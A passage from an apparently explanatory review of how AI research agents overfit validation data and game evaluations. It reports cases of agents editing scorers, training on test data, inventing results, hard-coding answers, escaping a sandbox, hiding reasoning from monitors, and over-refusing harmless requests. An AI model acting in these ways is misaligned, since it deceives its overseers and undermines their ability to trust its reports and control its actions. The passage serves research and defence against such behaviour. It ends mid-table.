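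The compression test is therefore good at detecting severe overfitting but not sensitive enough to detect mild overfitting. If a model's accuracy is 94%, its copy can score 4.7 points lower and still pass, yet choosing the top scorer among 100 equally good models would inflate the score by less than a point on 5,000 examples. The direct comparison with the test set is better evidence against mild overfitting. The formal bound for a 32-token prompt is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, it allows a gap of about 20 points because it treats every possible string of tokens as a strategy.

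A short prompt may also be enough partly because Claude already knows what works on CIFAR-10, a benchmark that researchers have tuned methods on for years. Some information about the validation set could have reached the copy that way. The synthetic gene data avoid this problem, and the copies passed at all four checkpoints there.

Earlier research on human-built models was also reassuring, as Bertran and colleagues recount. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped on both, but models that did better on the old sets generally did better on the new ones. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in over 100 Kaggle competitions. One explanation, from Horia Mania and colleagues, is that competing models make similar predictions, which reduces the effect of luck, as in the correlation example above.

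### Small validation sets

Hu and Tang found much larger gaps when a language model improves its own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instruction for tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic. The software scored each version on the same validation set every round and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The test set was 600 other examples.

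At the end, the validation score exceeded test accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 validation examples and by 1 to 5 points with 256. After the first round, most rewrites made the current instruction worse. Only 4% to 39% improved it, depending on the model and task, so many apparent improvements were harmful changes that scored well by chance.

GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, had the same problem. Hu and Tang compared the gains implied by its validation scores with the gains on the test set. TREC is a question classification task, Banking77 contains bank customers' questions, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

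| Task and starting point | Validation examples | Gain on validation set | Gain on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, basic prompt | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77, basic prompt | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, basic prompt | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC, GEPA's own best prompt | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77, GEPA's own best prompt | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| TREC, GEPA's own best prompt | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
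| Banking77, GEPA's own best prompt | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Luck makes up most or all of the reported gain where the search found little or no real improvement. On GSM8K, for example, the model was already solving 95% of the problems before the search, so it had little room to improve. These figures describe GEPA's internal scores. Its developers reported results on separate test sets, so their published gains don't have this bias.

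A search can still find a good candidate when its validation score is inflated. GEPA's test gains were no larger with 256 validation examples than with 16, probably because the smaller set left enough computing budget to try about ten times as many candidates. In the simpler self-improvement loop, however, using the larger set raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's test gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points.

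Keeping the same validation set also partly limits the effect of luck. An instruction that won by luck has a score that is too high, so a later version needs a real improvement or even more luck to replace it. With 16 examples, the measured gains of versions that replaced an earlier winner were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with a predicted 9.7 points for a fresh validation set. However, the loop may keep a lucky instruction and reject better ones.

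Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't help. On TREC, requiring a statistically significant improvement reduced the final test gain by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one, because it rejected too many real improvements. Hu and Tang recommend keeping 64 examples that the loop never uses and scoring only the first and final instructions on them. Scoring both takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop uses with 16 validation examples. This method removes the bias and reduces the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

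### Noisy scores on Kaggle tasks

Agents that enter Kaggle competitions usually produce many candidate submissions and pick one by its validation score. In a 2025 study, Edan Toledo and colleagues at Meta found that picking by test score instead would have raised the share of runs that won medals on MLE-bench by 9 to 13 percentage points. They also found that performance could fall as the search continued, which they attributed to overfitting.

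That comparison exaggerates the loss, because the test score also depends partly on luck. Even if all the candidates were equally good, picking the one with the highest test score would appear to improve performance. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) makes this point about its own results on mathematics problems, where picking by test score raised accuracy from 46.0% to 49.0% with one model and from 29.0% to 32.5% with another.

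Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, a later study from Meta, traced the decline to noisy evaluation. In the earlier setup, each agent divided the data itself and reported its own score. A program could look good because of an easy split or a bug in its scoring code, and one such bug could mislead the rest of the search. AIRA2 instead uses what they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation:

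1. Before the search, software divides the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission.
2. The agents see only the labels in the training part.
3. Separate software scores every program on the same search data and returns only the score.
4. After the search, the software picks the program that does best on the last 10%.

They tested AIRA2 on 30 competitions and measured its percentile rank, its simulated position on the human leaderboard.

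| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The paper's text reports a benefit of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than the table implies. Either way, the agents kept improving for three days with the new method, even though it set aside a fifth of the training data.

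Using the separate 10% to choose the submission made almost no difference. It should have led to clearly better programs if the agents had been overfitting the search data. Test performance also kept rising when the submission was chosen by search score. The benefit therefore came mainly from scoring every program on the same data and outside the agent's control. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

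*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compares the submission that scored best on validation to the one that scored best on the test set. The gap was 6.8 percentile points when the agent started afresh for each attempt and 1.9 when it worked in one 24-hour session. Consistent scoring may also explain this result, because an agent can reuse its validation code within a single session, which makes its scores easier to compare.

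In a further experiment on 14 competitions, they ran three sessions in parallel on the same machine.

| Setup | Percentile of chosen submission | Percentile of best submission | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Three sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three sessions that exchange messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

Some increase is inevitable because three sessions produce more submissions to pick the best from in hindsight. But when the sessions exchanged messages, the chosen submission also got worse, while the best one stayed about as good. The agents still found good programs but were less able to recognise them.

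### A search that learned nothing general

A clear case of overfitting comes from an attempt to make a benchmark cheaper to run. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent for a method that would pick 32 of 107 computer-use tasks and use a model's results on those 32 to predict its score on all 107. The agent had results from six models. The software validated each method by fitting it to five of the models and measuring the error on the sixth, repeating this until each model had been held out once. A seventh model served as the test.

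Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, which made it look as if the agent had almost solved the problem. But the error on the seventh model, which was new, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

The data included hundreds of results on individual tasks, but the goal was to predict the score of a new model, so the validation set effectively contained only six examples. The agent could change both the choice of tasks and the prediction formula, which gave it many ways to fit six numbers. The test error of 4.00 points is a rough estimate because it comes from only one model, but if the typical error were close to 0.01, the test would very likely have shown a much smaller error.

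### When the test score makes the choice

Some automated systems remove the distinction between validation and test data. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run experiments and write papers about them. In both systems, the language model that decides which experiment to develop or report can see the test scores.

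To find out whether the test scores mattered, researchers took five versions of an experiment from each of 20 projects. Version 1 had the best training, validation and test results, and version 5 the worst. The researchers then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged.

| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
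|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Version 5 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the version with the worst validation result had the best test score, the AI Scientist v2 chose it about half the time. The experiment used extreme conflicts between the two scores, so it doesn't measure how much this selection inflates results in ordinary use. By the calculation at the start, the inflation would be small with a large test set and a few versions, but readers of the finished paper couldn't tell how many versions the system had compared. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify projects with this kind of selection. It was right 53.5% of the time when given only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 70% of the time when also given the logs and code.

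Software can prevent this problem by withholding the test set. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of machine learning research tasks, gives agents only validation results for 100 experiments. It then runs the version with the best validation result once on the test set.

Even an untouched test set can't show whether a gain depends on knowledge that applies only to that benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studied 16 attempts to improve the software around an agent. Choosing the final version on validation data improved test results in some of them but didn't reliably prevent overfitting. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the gains on the test set were almost as large as those during the search. Much of the gain came from facts about the benchmark that a stronger model had written into the software. These facts were equally useful on the search,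 validation and test tasks, so the gap between search and test gains stayed small.

### What separates the mild cases from the severe ones

The number of queries explains surprisingly little of the inflation. Bertran and colleagues found no visible gap after several hundred queries in their main experiments, while 34 queries made the validation error meaningless for Aggarwal and colleagues. This difference comes mostly from the amount of data. The smallest validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments had 5,000 examples. At that size, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.6 points. With 16 examples, the standard error is 10 points.

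The number of queries matters more when an agent can combine what it learns from them. Picking the best of K unrelated attempts inflates the score roughly in proportion to √(ln K), which grows very slowly. In the majority-vote example, the inflation at first grew in proportion to √K. Ordinary research agents seem closer to picking the best of K attempts, since they mostly try familiar methods and keep the ones that work.

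Noise is most harmful when it changes between attempts. An agent that scores one program on 100 different random samples of 1,000 examples and keeps the highest result inflates its score by 3.2 points, the same as an agent that tries 100 equally good models. If the sample is fixed, rerunning the program can raise the score only through randomness in its training. Hidden Consistent Evaluation works partly by preventing this resampling.

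The other factors matter much less when an agent has access to the examples. A score on 5,000 examples contains at most about 12 bits of information, and the Ladder's answer contains one bit. But an agent that can open the validation file can train on all the labels at once, as Bertran and colleagues' explorers did when they had access.

### What changes when the score trains weights

All of these studies used search and kept the weights fixed, so the claims below about training on a validation score are inferences except where a study is named.

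Training uses many more scores. In Si and colleagues' experiment on ideas for training a mathematics model, the policy sampled 10,240 ideas. Even if each idea had received only a one-bit answer, the bound for 5,000 examples would be ±84 points without a limit on improvements. That is too wide to give useful protection against overfitting, though it doesn't show that the policy overfits.

A policy can also store what it learns about the validation set in billions of weights, whereas a search agent has only its prompt and files. Suppose programs using the random seed 17 happen to score 0.3 points higher on the 500 patients in the earlier hospital example. The policy can learn to write "17" without seeing a label. In the same way, it could learn which thresholds, features and model settings suit those particular patients.

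If the validation set is fixed, a program that scores well by chance on its patients would do so every time, so the luck would not average out and each round would reinforce the program again. GRPO could make the problem worse late in training, when the programs in a group are nearly equally good, because it magnifies small differences in reward.

Scoring each round on new examples from a large pool should help, because a program that scored well by luck in one round would have no advantage in the next. Hu and Tang tried this in one search setting with three runs, and it didn't increase the final gain. It might help more in training, which averages over many more scores. Training on many tasks should also help, because a trick that suits one validation set wouldn't raise scores on the others. The studies that trained on over a hundred competitions and tested on different ones found gains,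 but those tests don't show how much the policies overfitted their training competitions.

The closest evidence from training comes from Turtel and colleagues, who saw overfitting on repeated forecasting questions, and from an Anthropic experiment that fitted a separate reward model to each half of a preference dataset. Neither study rewarded the policy for the held-out performance of a model it had built.

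Researchers could also use the split-half design to repeat the Kaggle experiment by Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, in which the same hidden labels supplied both the rewards and the final scores. They would compute rewards from half of those labels, test on the other half, and track the gap between the two scores as training continues.

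## How agents raise the score without doing the task

An agent can also raise its score through evaluation gaming, which doesn't depend on luck. More data helps far less against gaming than against overfitting. In the hospital example, an agent that copied the outcomes or rewrote the scoring script would score 100% whether there were 500 patients or 50,000.

Fresh data can still expose gaming if they don't contain what the agent exploited. The right safeguard therefore depends on whether that was the data, the labels, the scoring code or the report of the agent's results.

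### Shortcuts in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses three prediction tasks, each built with a deliberate shortcut. The agent gets a training set, a public test set and a program that scores its predictions on the public set. The shortcut doesn't work on a second test set, which is hidden from the agent.

- In the first task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user, and the same users appear in the training and public test sets. The target is a learnable function of the features plus a random offset for each user. Averaging a user's training targets reveals the offset, but the hidden set contains only new users.
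- In the second, every public test row has near-copies in the training set with the same target.
- In the third, the labels are coin flips. A program that consistently scores above 50% must have fitted the public labels.

Seven agents attempted 180 tasks each. Two AI judges, which saw the programs, logs and hidden scores, classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% with repeated users, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. In the regression tasks, the typical hacked program's error was 1.005 higher on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with 0.012 for the other programs.

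These rates depend partly on what counts as hacking. The basic instructions banned direct use of the test labels, but not looking up a user's earlier targets. Such lookups would be a sensible method for a company whose future customers are mostly its current ones. However, an explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8 percentage points.

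Increasing the data from 100 rows to 100,000 lowered the overall rate from 70.7% to 47.9%, perhaps because the real pattern became easier to learn. The rate did not fall this way on the task with repeated users, where the shortcut works equally well with any amount of data.

### Leaked labels and forbidden models

Labels can leak even when the agent's files don't contain them, because many benchmarks are on the internet. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to train a small base model for a particular benchmark. A base model has learned only to predict text. The agents could search the web and choose their own data and methods, but the rules banned training on the benchmark's test questions, changing the scoring code and starting from a different model.

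The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score of four base models on seven benchmarks from 7.5% to 23.2%. The base models' developers averaged 51.1% with their own chat versions. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% with one of the base models, compared with 44.8% for the developer's own version of that model.

An AI judge checked the agents' code and data for violations. In an extended round of tests, it raised 23 flags for contamination, which means using test material in training. Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. Flagged runs got the untrained model's score, so the violations that the judge caught did not produce Opus's lead. The agents contaminated their training data in four ways:

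- They trained directly on the test questions.
- They copied test questions into data that they described as synthetic.
- They studied which test questions the model got wrong and wrote training examples to match.
- They used another public dataset that included problems derived from the benchmark.

Some violations look like mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the test questions of one benchmark because a public copy had labelled them "train". Other violations are hard to explain as mistakes. Opus 4.6 once changed the function names in copied programming problems but kept the logic and tests. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished chat model instead.

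### Changes to the scoring code

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents compromise a score by altering the scorer or reading test data during training. The agents worked on credit risk, image classification and the sentiment of short texts. Each run used a fresh copy of the files, and software recorded the agent's edits and the files its training code opened.

The software then compared the score from the agent's copy of the scoring script with a trusted score from a reference program. In the setups with a locked scorer, the reference program ran from an untouched copy outside the agent's workspace. The software counted a mismatch as a compromise only if it also found evidence that the agent had changed the scorer or read forbidden files. This requirement prevented false alarms in control runs, where the two scores disagreed in up to 6% of cases even without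 any edits.

Atinafu and Cohen tested two defences against scripted attacks and against ordinary agents prompted only to improve the metric. The table shows how often each compromise succeeded.

| Defence | Scripted change to the scorer | Scripted reading of test data | Ordinary agents, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Locked scorer | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No access to test data during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
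| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each defence stopped one kind of compromise but had no effect on the other. Locking the scorer was enough to stop the ordinary agents, because they compromised nothing else. It would not have been enough in PostTrainBench, where most violations involved test data.

The 50% figure is a poor estimate of how often agents in general alter their scorers. The runs were split evenly between two agent designs, so one design could have edited the scorer every time and the other never. The underlying models were also old and small, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

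### Invented results

An agent can report a number it never measured, without tampering with the data or the scorer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to train and evaluate a classifier. The checker tested only whether the report contained three accuracy measures and whether a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up plausible values and submitted an empty model file. The submission passed, and only a recalculation on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

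Thaman tested 13 models on long tasks in data processing, log analysis and code optimisation. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. Skipping or faking a required step was the most common exploit, at 31% of the total. Exploits rose sharply once a task included a fifth step, the first one graded on data the agent couldn't see. The agent could check its own work on the earlier steps, so it had less uncertainty to avoid by taking a shortcut. Hidden grading makes faked work easier to catch, but it may also make agents more likely to fake it.

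### Two agents and one visible score

A developer can get misleading scores without any tampering. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026) found this on a real product. The program takes an error-prone speech transcript and has to identify which Quran verses the person recited, split the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that aren't recitations. The score is the sum of the errors on these three parts, so lower is better. A program that does nothing scores 2.

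Claude Code (running Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) started with the same files and instructions, and each had three runs of up to an hour to improve a program. In the first study, the score came from all 258 recordings, and the error report printed the correct verses whenever a program got them wrong.

All six runs arrived at much the same algorithm. Claude Code then stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and refused to add special cases for single recordings. Codex ran up to 30 experiments and wrote answers into its programs, which contained between 19 and 41 verse identifiers, while Claude Code's contained none. The instructions did not forbid writing in answers, and Codex's average score was about a tenth of Claude Code's.

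Suppose two agents write equally good programs that each fail on 10 of 100 visible recordings, and one agent then hard-codes the right answers for its 10 failures. That program's visible error drops from 10% to zero, but both programs would still fail on about 10% of new recordings. The score doesn't distinguish a better algorithm from a list of answers, so if the two programs were in the same GRPO group, the update would make the hard-coded one more probable and the other less probable.

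In a second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings as a hidden set, told both agents about it, stopped printing the correct verses, and isolated the runs from one another.

| Average error score | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study, hidden recordings, without the rejection part | 0.121 | 0.085 |

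The memorised answers disappeared, but the design makes it impossible to tell which of the four changes was responsible. Codex had a worse total than Claude Code on the hidden recordings because one run accepted one of the only two recordings that weren't recitations, which worsened that run's score by 0.5. Codex's programs were better on the other two parts of the total. Codex, which had memorised answers in the first study, was therefore not a worse programmer than Claude Code, but the visible score had greatly exaggerated its lead.

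### How common gaming is in current models

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects reward hacking rates from several evaluations. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one programming test. The software company Cursor had an AI model check 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of real software problems. In 63% of the successful ones, the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. The research group Transluce judged that nearly 2% of ordinary coding sessions with users involved severe cheating, such as flagrantly overstating what the agent had achieved.

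These figures measure different things. Looking up a published fix would be good practice in most programming jobs, and it is cheating here only because the benchmark is meant to measure problem solving. Tasks also differ in how easy they are to exploit, so a single rate can't describe how often a model cheats across all tasks.

Agents can cheat so often that a capability estimate becomes almost meaningless. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR wanted to estimate how long a person would need for tasks that the model could complete half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

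More capable models do not consistently cheat more. Rogero cites two evaluations in which they generally did, though one developer's models were an exception in each, and a third in which they cheated less. How hard a task is to solve honestly seems to matter more than capability. When Thaman made the tasks harder without adding new exploits, the cheating rate rose for all 13 models, including the two that had started at zero.

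### What training on a gameable reward does to a model

In all the experiments described so far, the agents' weights were fixed. If a training reward has the same weaknesses, training makes every successful exploit more likely to recur. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained base. V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitation, used exploits in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, whose later training was only reinforcement learning. Because all of their later training differed, the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the gap.

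Training might also teach a model a general habit of pursuing whatever the scorer rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a policy could start by exploiting one weakness and then develop this habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for it in OpenAI's o3 by giving the model different beliefs about what users, developers and the grader prefer. Rogero reports that o3 tended to follow the grader's preferences when they conflicted with human instructions, and did so more as its training progressed.

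In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the effects reach beyond scored tasks. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, through synthetic documents or the prompt, and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed those hacks. The model learned to cheat, and in separate evaluations it also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

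Replications with open models gave weaker and less consistent results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models on programming contest problems with three available hacks. When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most training settings. Even in the most misaligned of these runs, misbehaviour averaged 4% to 6% across evaluations. The rates were higher in one evaluation, which tests whether a model will frame a colleague. One model did so in 27% of cases, and another, taught about the hacks through documents, in 65%.

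Some of this misbehaviour had causes other than hacking. The synthetic documents alone made two of the models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began, and one control model, trained in the same way but with the hacks disabled, also became slightly more misaligned. A model can also cheat often without becoming broadly misaligned. GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack from the prompt but became hardly more misaligned than its control.

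Other experiments suggest that the effect doesn't depend on Anthropic's setup. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes one in which GPT-4.1 became misaligned after imitating examples of reward hacking that researchers had screened for harmful content. In another experiment, GRPO with an AI grader produced stronger misalignment in open models than supervised fine-tuning did with the same number of samples.

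None of these experiments used a forecast score or a p-value as the reward. An agent rewarded for held-out performance writes and runs code, so it has many of the same opportunities to cheat. A policy that only outputs a probability has fewer, although it can still exploit leaked outcomes. The risk increasingly matters in practice for agents that train models, because *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates tasks similar to PostTrainBench's to collect examples for training agents. If contamination in those examples goes undetected, the agents could learn it.

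Anthropic's researchers had some success with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt says that hacking is acceptable. A model that hacks is then following instructions, which seems to stop the hacking from leading to wider misalignment, though nobody fully understands why. In Golechha and colleagues' replication, however, the prompt that asked for hacks produced the highest average misalignment, although the rates were low and the margins of error wide. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment until something in the context triggers it. Inoculation also leaves the score as misleading as before, because the model still earns its reward by cheating.

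### What safeguards stop and what they miss

A common view is that agents can game scores because most scorers are badly protected, so gaming doesn't make statistical rewards useless for tasks that involve running code. Thaman found that stricter checks, protected files and less access to unnecessary data cut exploits from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The share of tasks solved fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

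| Safeguard | What it does | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring process | Prevents edits to the scorer | A secure sandbox | Leaked labels and shortcuts in the data |
| Hidden labels | Prevent copying and memorising | Fewer examples to learn from | Public copies and repeated scoring |
| Access logs | Reveal forbidden reads | Somebody or something must review them | Reads that the software doesn't record |
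| Trusted re-scoring | Exposes altered or invented results | Extra computing time | Flaws in the trusted scorer or its data |

Atinafu and Cohen found that a locked scorer, which combines separate scoring with trusted re-scoring, made ordinary agents' runs about 25% to 31% longer, while blocking test data added only a few per cent. Their logger can miss files opened by programs the agent starts, so a clean log doesn't prove that the agent stayed within the rules.

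Running the scorer in a separate process protects it only if the agent can't escape its sandbox. Rogero recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped onto the internet during an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Smaller leaks can matter too. During the recitation experiments, one Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version history, and Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated runs and gave each new one a fresh copy of the files with no version history.

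When data are scarce, hidden labels can take up a large share of them. The recitation study gave up 41% of its recordings and still had too few non-recitations for a reliable total. A model can also overfit to hidden labels that supply its training rewards. Re-scoring has to happen before each weight update, because by the time the model is finished, training has already reinforced the exploits.

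Instructions are easier to implement but unreliable. In a 2025 test that Rogero cites, METR observed hacking in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the agent to use methods the task's designer likely intended. In a small trial on PostTrainBench by Prasad and colleagues, asking agents to log their experiments appeared to reduce cheating, from two of three runs to none of three. In the larger BaitBench experiments, asking agents to judge the validity of each logged result made almost no difference. Agents hacked in 56.3% of runs with the request and 55.6% without it.

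Developers can also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In Thaman's tests, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, so a monitor that relied on such statements would miss the other 28%. But if the monitor's verdict is part of the reward, the policy can learn to hide its reasoning and keep hacking. Golechha and colleagues found a similar problem without a monitor, when a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model made one policy more likely to hack while its written reasoning described an honest solution.

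Some failures, such as the program that skipped machine learning in the tweet task, would pass every check in the table. Preventing these failures requires a better metric or a person who reads the program.

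## Whether a high score means the research was good

An agent can raise its score without gaming it and still have a method that works nowhere else. Much research also has no metric. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on a research problem that has a metric.

### Measuring what a weak teacher passes on

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a capable model (the student) using only labels from a weaker one (the teacher). The teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers is better.

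The metric is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

All three quantities measure performance on the same test data, and the ceiling is the student's performance when it trains on the true labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher's labels and reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

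Dividing by the gap also magnifies noise. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. In the example, that is 0.07 on the PGR scale.

### Nine agents and two people

The researchers started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own sandbox with no access to the true labels. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore, such as reweighting the training data. To test a method, an agent trained a student model, sent the student's predictions to a server and received a PGR. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and they shared their findings and code. They used the PGR to guide their search, but the researchers did not use it to train the agents.

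Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent methods while the researchers only tuned existing ones.

Some of the agents' methods were real research ideas. One, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose teacher labels best fit the student's internal representation of the data. When the agents started without separate research directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Si and colleagues saw the same convergence during training, but here it happened without weight updates.

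### Exploits that passed the usual checks

The agents also found four kinds of exploit, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- Shortcuts in the data. In a second task, checking answers to mathematics problems, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher.
- Chosen random seeds. Agents trained a model with many seeds and kept the one with the best score.
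- Labels inferred from feedback. Agents worked out some of the hidden labels from the scores they received.
- Running code. In a third task, judging whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs against tests instead of learning from the teacher.

PGR depends only on how accurate the predictions are, so it does not show how the agent produced them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers found and disqualified the entries that exploited shortcuts or ran code. They also used only the chat task for the main search, because the other two were easier to exploit.

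Choosing seeds and inferring labels both depend on repeated scoring, but limiting submissions suppressed these exploits only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the exploits returned. The server also gave a full score each time, which reveals far more than the Ladder's single bit.

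An out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source than the training data, is meant to expose methods that rely on the quirks of one dataset. The mathematics task had one, using AIME competition problems. Methods that exploited shortcuts still scored well on it, presumably because the most common answer tends to be right there too. The shortcut of running code also carries over to new data, since it works on programs from any source. The out-of-distribution data were also part of the test set, which the agents could query without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set.

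### From the chat task to a production model

The researchers concluded that methods found this way need testing on entirely new datasets. They took two of the agents' best methods from the chat task and applied them to mathematics and code, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but did worse than the weak teacher on code. It relied on the student's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

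They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested on the production system.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely for the method to work. One trial of one method is weak evidence that the approach fails at scale, but it shows that a high PGR on small models does not guarantee a gain on a large one.

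### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems instead of one. They included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train each problem out of a small open model. Three to five benchmarks per problem supplied the score. For each benchmark, the software computed

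share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

This resembles PGR with a perfect score as the ceiling. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares, which is 0 if any benchmark fails to improve. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary mean is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. Language models graded some of the benchmarks, so this score was not purely statistical.

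The design also made some of the earlier exploits harder. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, and they never saw the test questions. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read each program before it ran. In a later check of 1,601 methods, the researchers found cheating in 39. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

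According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten problems, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods generally still worked in longer conversations with an AI auditor and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Scoring methods on several benchmarks seems to have been essential. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. When only one benchmark counted toward the score, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. On a single jailbreak benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that didn't.

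Even with several benchmarks, the top-scoring method was not reliably the best. Chen and colleagues had the AI auditor rate methods at different leaderboard ranks on a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
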